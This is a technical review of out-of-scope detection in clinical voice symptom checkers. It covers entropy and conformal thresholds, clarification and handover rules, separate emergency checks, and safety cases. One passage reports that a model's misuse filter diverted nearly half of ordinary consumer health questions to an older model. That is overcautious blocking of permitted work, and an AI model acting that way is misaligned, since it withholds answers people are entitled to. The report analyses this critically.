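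Clinicians may find it hard to say exactly how harmful a missed complaint is, but a rough estimate is often enough to set the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.5 prevents three misses but adds 95 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is worse than about 32 unnecessary questions. Raising it from 1.0 to 1.5 is worthwhile only if a miss is less harmful than about three unnecessary questions. For any estimate in between, 1.0 is the best of the three thresholds.

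The formula also implies that the system should flag a single utterance if the probability that it is out of scope, given its score, exceeds C_F / (C_F + C_M). With the assumed costs, this threshold is 1/21, or about 5%, so flagging can be right even when an utterance is much more likely to be in scope. To convert entropy into this probability, a developer needs labelled in-scope and out-of-scope utterances and a realistic value of π.

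Giving every miss the same weight is a simplification. Answering a question about a microwave as if it were a skin complaint wastes time, while recording new numbness as ordinary knee pain could delay treatment. If the clinic has enough examples, it can estimate the miss rate for urgent complaints separately and give those misses more weight. The weight of a false alarm also depends on how the system responds to the flagged utterance, since a call from a nurse uses more resources than asking the patient a question.

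### Split conformal calibration

Labelled out-of-scope utterances are often scarce. Split conformal calibration sets a threshold with in-scope utterances alone:

1. Train the classifier and fix every setting that affects its scores, such as the temperature and the number of dropout passes.
2. Collect n in-scope utterances that played no part in training or in choosing those settings.
3. Compute their entropies and sort them from lowest to highest.
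4. For a false-alarm limit α, calculate k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and use the k-th smallest entropy as the threshold.
5. Flag any new utterance whose entropy is above it.

With 199 calibration utterances and a 5% limit, k is 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the threshold is the 190th smallest entropy. If a new in-scope utterance comes from the same source as the calibration set, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined entropy ranking. The system flags it only if it takes one of the ten highest places, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%. Ties can only lower this probability.

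The argument holds for any shape of entropy distribution and any quality of classifier, provided the calibration and future utterances are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. A 5% limit also requires at least 19 calibration utterances, since with fewer k would be larger than n.

### What the guarantee covers

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets a clinic might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, stress that an organisation with only one calibration set may be unlucky. They use a known result that the false-alarm rate of a particular system follows a Beta distribution, here Beta(10, 190). The rate then has a 95% range of about 2.4% to 8.4%, and a 46% chance of being above the 5% limit. Across that range, the chance of at least one false alarm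 in ten independent turns rises from 22% to 58%.

Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked this on photographs of house numbers. They drew 53 separate calibration sets of 10,000 images each, and the resulting false-alarm rates closely followed the predicted distribution.

A clinic can reduce the variation with more data. With 1,999 calibration utterances, the 95% range narrows to about 4.1% to 6.0%. Alternatively, the clinic can use the 194th smallest of the 199 scores as the threshold instead of the 190th. This lowers the chance that the true rate exceeds 5% to about 6%, but the higher threshold leads to more missed out-of-scope utterances. Bates and colleagues also developed corrections that hold for every threshold at once, which are useful for comparing several limits on the same data.

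None of these rules limits how many out-of-scope utterances the system misses. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) states that its conformal thresholds control false alarms but do not guarantee detection. The system will still accept the report of a numb knee if its entropy is low, however carefully the developer calibrates the threshold.

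Limiting misses requires a calibration set of out-of-scope utterances. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) reviews methods that use held-out examples of one class to bound the errors on that class. With 199 out-of-scope utterances, a system that flags every utterance scoring at or above the 20th smallest score will miss at most 10% of out-of-scope requests on average. This bound applies only to future requests that resemble the collected ones, and a clinic cannot collect complaints it has not anticipated. The limits on misses and false alarms may also conflict. If holding misses to 10% requires a threshold of at most 0.6 nats and holding false alarms to 5% requires at least 1.2, no threshold satisfies both, and the clinic needs a better detector or a looser limit.

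Changed conditions can break the false-alarm guarantee too. Li and colleagues found in *SCOPE* that thresholds set at a 5% limit rejected between 13% and 100% of paraphrased requests, depending on the score. A new speech recogniser or a new group of patients could have a similar effect. The guarantee also fails if the calibration set contains sentences from the training data, as a random split of the York dataset probably would. The Beta calculation also assumes that utterances are independent, and several from one patient provide less information than the same number from different patients.

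### Acting, asking or rejecting

A single threshold allows only two decisions. Conformal intent classification and clarification (CICC) allows a third, because it produces a set of plausible intents. den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition*, calibrate it as follows:

1. For each calibration utterance, compute 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct intent.
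2. Sort these scores and take the k-th smallest, q, with the same formula for k as before.
3. For a new utterance, include every intent whose probability is at least 1 − q.

On average, this set contains the correct intent at the chosen rate, such as 95%, provided the utterance is in scope and exchangeable with the calibration data. If the set contains one intent, the system acts on it. If it contains two to seven, the system asks the patient to choose between them. If it contains more than seven, the system rejects the utterance and either asks the patient to rephrase or hands over to a person. The researchers chose seven to avoid overloading users.

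Suppose a classifier has 25 intents and the cut-off, 1 − q, is 0.03. If "my knee has hurt since Tuesday" gets a probability of 0.97 for knee pain and less than 0.03 for everything else, the system acts. If the probability is split evenly between shoulder pain and muscle pain, the system asks a question. A uniform prediction gives every intent 0.04, which is above the cut-off, so all 25 enter the set and the system rejects the utterance. If the cut-off were 0.05, the uniform prediction would produce an empty set. The published algorithm has no rule for this case and would ask a question with no options, so a developer should treat an empty set as a rejection.

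These are some of the results:

| Dataset | Target rate | Correct intent in the set | Single intent | Average options per question | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150, in-scope only | 99% | 99% | 97% | 2.66 | Under 1% |
| HWU64 | 95% | 95% | 82% | 2.81 | 1% |
| Banking77 | 97% | 98% | 73% | 2.84 | 4% |
| A bank's Dutch-language data | 90% | 91% | 25% | 3.46 | 11% |

The "correct intent" and "single intent" columns exclude rejected utterances. The method met its target on all four datasets, but the bank's own data required many more questions. Even with the lowest target, the system acted directly on less than a quarter of the bank's utterances and asked a question about two thirds of them. A clinic's data will probably resemble the bank's more than CLINC150.

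The guarantee does not apply to out-of-scope utterances, because they have no correct intent to include. Standard CICC treats only its rejections as out-of-scope, which gave an F1 of only 0.07 on CLINC150. When den Hengst and colleagues tuned the target rate and the maximum set size on calibration data that included out-of-scope examples, F1 rose to 0.91 on CLINC150 and from 0.76 to 0.90 on Banking77.

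The tuned version uses a higher target rate, which makes the sets for unfamiliar sentences larger. The researchers warn that the same settings would cause many long questions in ordinary conversations. The Banking77 test was also easy, because its out-of-scope examples were airline enquiries. CICC depends on the same probabilities as entropy, so it would still act on the numb-knee utterance if knee pain were the only intent above the cut-off.

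### Separate thresholds for intents

With one threshold for the whole system, false-alarm rates can differ widely between intents. Suppose patients describe headaches in a few common phrases but describe dizziness in many different ways. Dizziness reports would then have higher entropies and cause most of the false alarms. Setting a separate threshold for each intent can correct this. It also lets a clinic require lower entropy before acting on a label that would end the conversation or send a patient home.

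The system has only the predicted intent when it decides whether to reject an utterance, so the developer should calibrate each intent's threshold on in-scope utterances that were predicted to have that intent. Alok and colleagues describe a smart-speaker design with a separate rejection module for each subject area, which lets each team choose its own balance between false acceptances and false rejections. This design performed about as well overall as a single module but required more maintenance.

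The main difficulty is collecting enough data, since a clinic would need 4,975 calibration utterances to have 199 for each of 25 predicted intents. The minimum of 19 per intent would satisfy the 5% limit on average, but the true rate for any one intent could easily be anywhere from 0.1% to 18%. A clinic with little data might pool similar intents and keep separate thresholds for the few where a wrong action is most dangerous.

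### Unequal false alarms between groups of patients

An overall false-alarm rate can also hide differences between patients. Suppose the rate is 3% for 80% of patients and 13% for the other 20%. If all patients speak equally often, the overall rate is 5%. In a ten-turn conversation with independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26% for the first group and 75% for the second.

Speech recognition is a likely source of such gaps, since a garbled transcript looks unfamiliar to the intent classifier. Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding disparities*, compared automatic transcripts of home-care patients in New York with careful manual ones. The word error rate counts substituted, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken:

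| Speech recogniser | Median word error rate, White patients | Median word error rate, Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's general system | 33% | 50% |
| Amazon's medical system | 37% | 54% |
| Whisper | 72% | 75% |

The gaps for the two Amazon systems were statistically significant, but the 860 utterances came from only ten patients. Amazon's general system also did worse on short utterances, with an average error rate of 86% on those of fewer than five words and 37% on those longer than 11. The researchers attribute this mainly to the software assigning words to the wrong speaker, which would be less of a problem on a telephone line with one patient. Still, patients often answer a symptom checker in a few words.

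Accents have similar effects. *Rethinking End-to-End Evaluation of Decomposable Tasks* (2021) found twice the word error rate for speakers whose first language was not English in a set of spoken commands for a home assistant. *You don't understand me!* (2024) reports nearly double the error rate for non-native speakers of Swedish reading sentences aloud, but two of the recognisers did about equally badly for both groups on spontaneous speech. Newer systems still have a gap. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) tested two commercial models that answer spoken questions directly. Their accuracy was 93.8% and 94.6% for General American voices, but 88.1% and 89.8% for Mandarin-accented ones, so the error rate nearly doubled.

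These studies measured transcription or answers, not out-of-scope flags, and a difference in word errors may not produce an equal difference in false alarms. An intent classifier can often label an utterance correctly despite a wrong word. *Exploring the Robustness of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems for Colloquial German Varieties* (2024) found that dialect grammar reduced intent recognition only slightly but made extracting details much harder. However, the classifier's output can have high entropy even when its label is correct, which can cause a false alarm.

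Rejecting uncertain predictions can also widen existing gaps in accuracy between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that rejection usually raises average accuracy, but the average can hide much smaller gains for some groups. Rejection worked better with models that were already equally accurate for all groups. Improving the recogniser and intent classifier for the patients they serve worst is therefore a better first step than adjusting the threshold.

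Calibrating a separate threshold for each group would equalise false alarms on average, but the group with worse transcripts would get a higher threshold, so the system would miss more of that group's unsupported complaints. The system would also have to know or guess each patient's group, which is hard to justify for race or accent. Grouping patients by the language they select at the start of the call is less intrusive.

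Another option is to use information about the recording itself. When Alok and colleagues added the recogniser's confidence and other speech features to their rejection module, the wrong interpretations it accepted fell from 4.2% to 3.8% of all utterances, and the correct ones it rejected fell from 2.3% to 1.9%. They did not report results by accent or dialect, so a clinic would have to check whether the patients with the most false alarms benefit. It would need enough in-scope and out-of-scope utterances from each group to measure false alarms and misses separately.

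## What the system should do when an utterance is flagged

When an utterance is flagged, the system should ask the patient to rephrase it, which clears up most false alarms. Each new attempt also risks matching an unsupported complaint to the wrong intent, so the system should usually ask only once and hand over to a person if the reply is also flagged. Every utterance needs a separate check for emergencies, because entropy measures the classifier's uncertainty, which has little to do with how urgent the message is.

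### The safety monitor

Aftab's thesis proposes a safety monitor between the intent classifier and the dialogue manager. If an utterance's entropy exceeds a single preset threshold, the monitor interrupts the conversation and either asks the patient to rephrase or, in critical and highly uncertain cases, immediately hands over to a clinician.

The dialogue manager never receives the flagged label, so it cannot open the wrong questionnaire or record the wrong symptom. The monitor should also save the patient's own words so that a clinician who takes over can read them instead of the classifier's guess.

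Aftab does not explain how the monitor would recognise a critical case. Entropy cannot identify one, since a question about wifi and a report of chest pain can have the same score. The predicted intent cannot reliably identify one either, because a high score means the prediction may be wrong.

The proposal also sets no limit on how many times the system can ask the patient to rephrase. Aftab expects clarifying questions to bring out words that move the utterance towards one intent and lower its entropy. That would help with an ambiguous in-scope utterance. If no intent covers the complaint, however, lower entropy means that the patient's new wording resembles the wrong intent.

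### Responses in order of burden

A system can do more than ask for rephrasing or call a clinician. These responses run roughly from the least to the most burdensome for the patient and the clinic:

| Response | Example | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the interpretation | "You have knee pain. Is that right?" | One intent is well ahead |
| Offer a short choice | "Is it shoulder pain, muscle pain or something else?" | Two or three intents are likely |
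| Ask for rephrasing | "What is the main problem, in one sentence?" | No intent stands out |
| Switch to buttons | A list of supported symptoms and "something else" | The patient's wording or the speech recogniser keeps causing trouble |
| Hand over to a person | "I'm passing your message to a nurse" | Clarification has failed, or the patient chose "something else" |
| Direct to urgent care | "Call 999 now" | The message may describe an emergency |

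The case for confirmation goes back to the 2018 study of Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant. Bickmore and colleagues concluded that a system advising patients without a clinician's oversight should either restrict what users can enter or confirm it before making a recommendation. Displaying the recognised words was not enough. Siri displayed them and participants trusted it most, but 21% of the tasks they attempted with it ended in a potentially harmful action. Alexa led to potential harm in only 1.4% of tasks, mainly because it failed on 92% of them and so rarely gave people anything to act on. The argument for confirming doubtful interpretations still applies to a system with a fixed list of intents.

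A confirmation question should name the complaint, since a patient with a numb knee would probably say yes to "Is this about your knee?" even if the system had misunderstood the problem. Patients should also be able to answer no easily. *Developing a Chatbot to Support Individuals With Neurodevelopmental Disorders* describes an early design that confused users when it did not understand them. The developers then let users report a wrong interpretation and enter the query again.

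Evidence for offering a choice comes from *An analysis of dialogue repair in virtual assistants*, in which participants liked replies that showed some understanding of the request. For example, if an assistant could not make out the name of an album, they preferred it to open a music or video app rather than search the internet. The study suggests that the search seemed to show less understanding and left more work to the user. Asking whether the patient means shoulder pain or muscle pain has the same advantage over "please rephrase". But the question needs a "something else" option, because otherwise the patient, like the classifier, has to choose from a fixed list even when nothing on it fits.

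The evidence for asking patients to rephrase is weaker. In *User Experiences of a Chatbot for Supporting the Self-Management*, users of a catheter care chatbot complained that it sent them back to the home menu without explaining how to reword a question. When one caregiver asked about disinfection, the chatbot told them to "go back to the beginning".

Patients may also leave out the important part when they try again. Participants in Bickmore and colleagues' study made a median of five attempts per task. One told Siri about a man who had held his chest and fallen down, but Siri garbled the sentence. The participant then asked only what to do "if a guy falls down" and decided to talk to the man, keep him still and press on any bleeding, which the study's judges rated as potentially fatal.

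Buttons avoid the wording problem, and developers can test every path through a fixed set of options. The list also shows patients what the system covers. Bickmore and colleagues also describe a voice diary for chronic pain that offers preset answers when it does not recognise a reply. But a list of supported symptoms leaves out unsupported ones, so it should include a "something else" option that connects the patient to a person.

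### Using the shape of the prediction

The monitor can use the probabilities to choose between these responses. These invented predictions come from a classifier with 25 intents, and all of them exceed a threshold of 1 nat:

| Probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 shoulder pain, 0.47 muscle pain, the rest spread evenly | 1.01 | Offer a choice between the two |
| 0.70 knee pain, the rest spread evenly | 1.56 | Confirm knee pain |
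| 0.10 on each of ten intents | 2.30 | Ask for rephrasing or hand over |

This requires the full list of probabilities, because entropy alone would rank the case with a clear favourite as more uncertain than the near tie. CICC, the conformal method described in the previous section, bases a similar decision on the number of plausible intents.

The shape of the distribution is only a guide to what the patient meant. In the York experiment, the wifi question had an entropy equivalent to fewer than three equally likely intents, so this approach might have offered a choice between "feeling cold" and another symptom. Someone asking about wifi would notice the mistake, but a patient with a numb knee who hears "knee pain or joint pain?" might pick the closer one, which is another reason to offer "something else" every time.

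### When to stop asking

A robot for stroke rehabilitation provides a worked-out set of escalation rules. Guerra, Soldi and colleagues (2026), in *Preclinical evaluation of a safety-aware multimodal robotic pipeline for human–robot interaction*, match speech to a fixed list of intents and label anything unclear as unknown or out of context. The robot then follows these rules:

- After an unclear reply, it asks for clarification or repeats its question. After three in a row, it alerts the therapist.
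- After a refusal, it reassures the patient and asks again. After a second consecutive refusal, it alerts the therapist.
- If the patient feels unwell, asks for help or wants to stop, it alerts the therapist at once and waits for a decision.

The researchers tested the robot on 16 healthy people, and no safety-related event interrupted a session. The study shows that the design can run but gives no evidence that three unclear replies is the right limit.

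A rough calculation suggests a lower limit for a symptom checker. Take the detector from the previous section, which catches 90% of out-of-scope utterances and has a 5% false-alarm rate, and suppose that 50 of 1,000 utterances are out of scope. If every rephrased utterance has the same error rates, independently of earlier attempts, and the system hands over anything it still flags, the results are:

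| Requests to rephrase | Unsupported requests handed over | Unsupported requests accepted under a wrong intent | Supported requests handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 5 | 47.5 |
| 1 | 40.5 | 9.5 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 36.5 | 13.5 | 0.1 |

Asking the patient to rephrase once avoids about 45 unnecessary handovers but nearly doubles the number of unsupported requests the system misses. Asking a second time avoids about two more handovers but misses another four unsupported requests, which is a poor trade-off if those requests include medical complaints.

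An accent that causes one false alarm will probably cause another, so more supported requests would reach a clinician than the table shows. Patients who repeat an unsupported complaint in similar words are also more likely to be flagged again, so the system would miss fewer of these complaints. A developer can measure both effects by collecting patients' second attempts as well as their first.

The monitor can also catch some of these misses by storing the first flag. If the rephrased utterance has low entropy, the system can confirm the new interpretation before acting on it and show the clinician both versions.

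### Why emergencies need a separate check

Suppose a telephone symptom checker has an intent for back pain but none for numbness or bladder problems. A patient says "my back is killing me and I can't feel when I need the toilet". Together, these symptoms can mean compressed nerves at the base of the spine, which need emergency treatment. But much of the sentence resembles an ordinary report of back pain, and the classifier gives that intent a probability of 0.97. With the rest spread over 24 other intents, the entropy is only 0.23 nats, so the monitor accepts the label and the system asks how long the pain has lasted.

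The patient adds, "it's gone numb between my legs". No intent fits, so the entropy rises to 2.2 nats and the monitor correctly flags the utterance. When the system asks the patient to rephrase, the patient shortens the message to "my back hurts". The classifier labels this with almost no uncertainty, and the system records ordinary back pain.

The monitor missed the first warning and flagged the second, but the patient got no emergency advice either time. A separate check would look for red-flag symptoms in the patient's words without using the predicted intent or the entropy. Here, it would connect the back pain with the loss of bladder sensation and tell the patient to go to an emergency department. The check has to run on every utterance and override all other replies, including a request to rephrase.

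*A Locally Executable AI System for Improving Preoperative Patient Communication* (Sato, Nagata and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions before tooth extraction or gastroscopy. It treats any utterance that does not closely match a stored medical question as small talk. The best classifier made only seven errors on 400 synthetic test utterances, but three of them sent medical questions to the small-talk model, including one about what to do for numbness in the tongue or lips. The researchers suggest adjusting the threshold or adding a keyword check. A safer default would be to treat an unmatched message as potentially medical.

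Keyword checks are easy to inspect but depend on an accurate transcript. The dementia-care prototype in *AI Caretaker* detected 26 of 30 clear emergencies. Nearly half of its transcription errors were missing keywords, and losing a word such as "chest" or "fell" can make the check miss an emergency even if the rest of the sentence is transcribed correctly.

A trained classifier can recognise less predictable wording. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, describe one in Ash, a mental health chatbot built on a language model. It reads everything the user writes, independently of the model that conducts the conversation:

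1. A fast model flags any message that might indicate suicide risk or self-harm. The developers tuned it to miss as few as possible.
2. A slower language model checks the flagged messages to remove false alarms.
3. If it confirms a suicide risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and ways to reach a person.

In 20,000 real conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 in which this classifier had missed signs of suicide risk or self-harm. The conversational model had given crisis resources in 77 of them. In one case, the classifier missed a user's invented code of shapes and colours for self-harm, which the conversational model interpreted correctly.

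The classifier caught at most 85% of the real cases among conversations that another language model had already marked as possible cases. The clinicians reviewed only those conversations, so the true number of misses may be higher. Four of the six researchers work for the company that makes Ash. A symptom checker with a fixed list of intents has no conversational model to catch what its emergency check misses, so it would depend more heavily on that check.

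Asking a language model how confident it is would not be an adequate substitute. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) collected 1,665 confidence ratings, and 95.6% were high, including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots classified as less urgent.

Clinicians also have to agree on what counts as an emergency. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the answer format and the information in each case strongly affect such figures. One disputed case was a patient with asthma who could still speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses. The benchmark required emergency care, but a clinician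 who audited the cases thought another answer was also defensible. A clinic should settle such cases before it writes the rules, or it cannot tell a missed emergency from a reasonable judgement.

### The cost of frequent fallback

Some systems try another way of matching the message instead of asking the patient a question. AIDA, an Italian chatbot about diabetes, uses BERT to match each message to one of 170 stored questions. If the confidence is below 0.4, it searches for keywords instead. Alloatti, Bosca and colleagues (2021) report in *Diabetes and conversational agents* that this rule-based component handled 32% of requests. The component also handles greetings and menu commands, so BERT's confidence may have fallen below 0.4 in fewer than 32% of requests. AIDA never hands over to a person, because the developers wanted to measure its performance without human correction.

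An expert checked 941 of the questions that users had asked:

| Result | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 394 | 42% |
| Wrong answer | 291 | 31% |
| Outside the chatbot's purpose, including insults | 133 | 14% |
| About diabetes, but not among the stored questions | 123 | 13% |

Near and distant out-of-scope questions were about equally common and together made up 27% of the total. The chatbot correctly answered only 58% of the questions it should have been able to answer. Alloatti and colleagues attribute many errors to misspelt or loosely used medical terms. They did not report separate results for the keyword search, so it is unclear whether it found correct answers to requests that would otherwise have failed or added wrong answers. A second search cannot help if no suitable answer is stored. The developers used the unsupported diabetes questions, many of them about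 particular foods, to find topics to add.

A fallback can also trigger far more often on health questions than its overall rate suggests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a filter sent requests related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this affected fewer than 5% of sessions. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter diverted 243 of 500 health questions (48.6%). Another 21 answers stopped partway through, so Fable 5 fully answered only 236.

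These results are evidence only about the drawbacks of a fallback that triggers too often, not about entropy, because the filter targeted misuse rather than the model's uncertainty. The rate varied from 26% for mental health questions to 89% for cancer questions. The filter diverted "Can low blood pressure cause blue lips?" but not the same question about high blood pressure. A clinic should therefore measure its fallback rate by subject as well as overall. It should also run its checks before the reply begins, because an answer that stops halfway may omit a warning.

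Adiniaev and colleagues did not record whether Opus 4.8 answered the diverted questions or what a user would have done next. In the older voice-assistant study, people gave up or ran out of time on most tasks. A patient who abandons a symptom checker may call a clinic, which is safe, or do nothing.

False alarms also take up reviewers' time. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week pilot with 125 people that used a deliberately sensitive safety classifier. The classifier flagged ten people, and clinicians read each flagged transcript within two hours. None of the ten needed a call. The researchers had excluded people with recent suicidal thoughts, so they expected few real emergencies. At the same rate, 10,000 users would generate about 57 reviews a day. Reviewers who rarely find a real problem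 may start to read less carefully, which would weaken the protection handover provides.

Grouping related alerts can reduce the work of reviewing them. A cancer service in Leicester asked 32 patients to report their symptoms daily through an app. *Implementing UK Oncology Nursing Society–Informed Digital Symptom Triage With Episode-Based Review* (Mohamed Azhar, Ray and colleagues, 2026) combined alerts about similar symptoms if they occurred within 48 hours of each other. This reduced 362 alerts to 62 episodes, of which 24 needed clinical action. A dialogue system could likewise send all the flagged utterances from one conversation as a single item, with any possible emergency at the top.

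### When no clinician is available

A handover works only if staff are available to receive it. Staff in Leicester watched the alerts from 9 am to 5 pm on weekdays, and 65 of the 134 most urgent alerts arrived outside those hours. The app told anyone with an urgent alert to call the service's 24-hour helpline, or to go to an emergency department if they felt unwell, so these patients did not have to wait for a reply. Even during staffed hours, the median time to a clinical response was 47 minutes, which is too long to wait in an emergency.

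The heart-monitoring service described in *Insights from a single centre implementation* has a similar arrangement. Its staff answer calls from 8 am to 8 pm, and at other times patients with red-flag symptoms are told to call the NHS advice line (111) or 999.

A symptom checker should check whether a nurse is available before it offers a handover. If one is, it can transfer the call. If not, it should say that nobody has read the message yet, when someone will, and whom to call if the problem gets worse. For a possible emergency, it should give the emergency number immediately, even when a nurse is on duty. A flagged message that might be medical should stay in the queue until a person has dealt with it, because a patient who hears "I'm passing this to a nurse" may reasonably stop looking for help.

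## Testing the safeguard and arguing that it is safe enough

A clinic that installs an entropy monitor needs evidence that the monitor catches enough unsupported complaints and that the rest of the system protects patients when the monitor fails. Safety engineers present this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Aftab's thesis contains a safety case for a voice system that telephones NHS patients after cataract surgery. The safety case requires the system to detect out-of-scope utterances with 90% accuracy but gives no test result showing whether it does. Supporting a 90% detection rate takes at least 29 test cases without a miss. The clinic must also keep checking after release, because a missed complaint does not trigger an alert.

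### The Hinata safety case

Aftab calls the system Hinata, a pseudonym. It asks patients about five symptoms: significant redness, severe pain, vision problems, new floaters and flashing lights. Speech recognition software transcribes the answers, and an intent classifier interprets them. At the end of the call, the system decides whether the patient should return to hospital for a review.

Aftab traced information through the system, considered what would happen at each step if it were missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong, and identified four hazards: under-referral, over-referral, late referral and mistaking one patient for another. In workshops, developers and clinicians rated each hazard's likelihood and the severity of its worst plausible outcome. They rated under-referral as major, because a missed retinal detachment can cause serious loss of vision, and over-referral as minor. They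 considered both unlikely.

Aftab multiplied severity by likelihood, which gave under-referral a risk score of 4 × 2 = 8 and over-referral 2 × 2 = 4. The NHS risk matrix in the thesis uses a scale from 1 to 5, on which the same ratings give 3 and 1, so scores from the two methods are not comparable. Both methods still classify under-referral as an undesirable risk and over-referral as an acceptable one.

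The low likelihood rating for under-referral also assumes that the classifier, the confirmation questions and the human reviewers work. The safety case needs separate evidence that they do, because otherwise its argument is circular. On the matrix, under-referral would still score 3 at medium likelihood, but it would score 4 at high likelihood, and reducing the risk would then be mandatory.

### From the hazard to the evidence

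The safety case uses Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that connects each claim to the claims and evidence that support it. This is the line from under-referral to out-of-scope detection:

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Under-referral of patients with cataract symptoms |
| Cause | The classifier assigns the wrong intent |
| Design recommendation | Add a fallback classifier and improve the training data |
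| System requirement | Trigger a fallback when the classifier's confidence is below a validated threshold |
| Model requirement | Detect out-of-scope utterances with at least 90% accuracy |
| Claim in the diagram | The model identifies out-of-scope intents with at least 90% confidence |
| Evidence | "OOD test results" |

The chain is useful because a developer who finds a weak detector can see which hazard it affects. But Aftab reports no figures from the "OOD test results", such as how many utterances the developers tested or how many the system caught. The evidence for the classifier's recall and F1 also lacks figures. Stakeholders agreed on the 90% target using internal statistics, and the developers may have the test results. Without these figures, a reader can judge the argument's structure but not whether Hinata meets the requirement.

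Aftab also presents the York symptom-checker experiment as quantitative support for requirements such as the detection threshold. That experiment used a different classifier, tested it on everyday questions and did not report a detection rate, so it cannot show that Hinata detects 90% of out-of-scope utterances.

Aftab was more open about missing evidence in another safety case, for a prototype that calculates insulin doses for gestational diabetes. The prototype had no mechanism for detecting uncertain predictions, so Aftab marked the claim about detecting them as undeveloped. A clinic should do the same with any detection claim that isn't supported by a test result.

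### What the 90% target leaves unclear

The requirement refers to 90% accuracy, but the diagram refers to 90% confidence. "Confidence" could mean the probability the classifier assigns to its prediction or the statistical certainty of a test result. Neither meaning is the share of out-of-scope utterances that the system catches.

Accuracy is also a poor target because it depends on the mix of test utterances. The following table compares a detector that never flags anything with one that catches 60% of out-of-scope utterances and has a 1% false-alarm rate:

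| Share of test set that is out of scope | Accuracy if nothing is flagged | Accuracy if 60% are caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 97% |
| 20% | 80% | 91% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% |

If only 5% of the test utterances are out of scope, a detector that never flags anything meets the target. A better requirement would limit both error rates. For example, it could require the system to catch at least 90% of near out-of-scope complaints and flag at most 5% of supported ones.

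It is also unclear how Hinata detects these utterances. One data requirement is at least 20 training examples of an out-of-scope intent. Entropy needs no such examples, so Hinata probably has a trained out-of-scope class, perhaps combined with a confidence threshold. Aftab mentions Monte Carlo dropout and entropy only as one possible mechanism. The safety case is therefore not evidence that entropy works in a deployed system.

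Aftab bases the minimum of 20 on experience with similar models. That minimum looks low for a class that must cover everything else a patient might say. On CLINC150, a much broader task, BERT recognised only 40% of out-of-scope queries after training on 100 examples.

### Confirmation, read-back and human review

Hinata has other barriers against under-referral. It confirms key symptoms during the call and reads back a summary for the patient to approve. Two reviewers can then compare what the system inferred with the transcript and, if the patient has consented, the recording.

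These barriers are weaker against unsupported complaints than against misheard symptoms. A patient with a drooping eyelid may approve a read-back that accurately summarizes the five supported symptoms but omits the eyelid. The read-back should therefore end with a question about any other problems, and a person should check the answer.

Human review also depends partly on the classifier. Aftab calls it mandatory, but says reviewers check a call when the AI is uncertain or as part of routine sampling. They see a confident error only if the call is in the sample.

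The share of calls that reviewers check can greatly affect how many unsupported complaints go undetected. Suppose, for illustration, that the classifier misses 10% of unsupported complaints, patients fail to correct 20% of those misses, and reviewers overlook 10% of the errors in the calls they check. If the failures are independent and reviewers check every call, 0.2% of unsupported complaints go undetected. If reviewers check only 5% of the calls in which the classifier was confident, 1.9% go undetected.

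The hazard analysis also covers errors by the supervisor, who may enter a decision too early, override a correct recommendation or delay a referral. Aftab recommends measures such as locking the decision fields until the summary is ready and showing the patient's transcribed words beside the system's interpretation. If the speech recogniser transcribed those words incorrectly, the supervisor can detect the error only by checking the recording.

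Aftab interviewed one technical and two clinical stakeholders about the safety case. They found the hazards realistic and the structure useful, and they considered human review an important safeguard. Their opinions support the choice of hazards but cannot establish how often the barriers fail. Aftab acknowledges that the sample was small and that no patients took part in the evaluation.

### Building the test set

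A sound test set contains several kinds of utterance, each with its own result. For a cataract follow-up system, it might include these:

| Group | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | "I keep seeing flashes of light" | Accept the right intent |
| Distant out-of-scope | "Has my parcel arrived?" | Flag |
| Near out-of-scope | "My eyelid has started to droop" | Flag |
| Ambiguous | "It's not quite right" | Ask what is wrong |
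| Noisy, supported | Flashing lights, reported with a television on | Accept, or ask the patient to repeat it |
| Noisy, out-of-scope | A drooping eyelid, reported with a television on | Flag |

If a developer combines the results for these groups, good results on easy questions about parcels can hide failures on questions about eyelids. Urgent complaints need a separate count for the same reason. The noisy examples should be recordings run through the system's own speech recogniser, because typed errors may not resemble the recogniser's mistakes.

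Most of the test utterances should come from patients. Hinata's data include consented patient conversations, manual stress tests and conversations between bots. Testers and bots can expose faults, but their sentences may be easier or stranger than those of patients, so results on them should be reported separately.

Aftab excludes ambiguous and near-duplicate examples from the training data to avoid confusing the classifier. A test set must keep the ambiguous ones, since patients will say them. Aftab also points out that nobody can verify the out-of-scope requirement unless the test data cover a representative range of such utterances.

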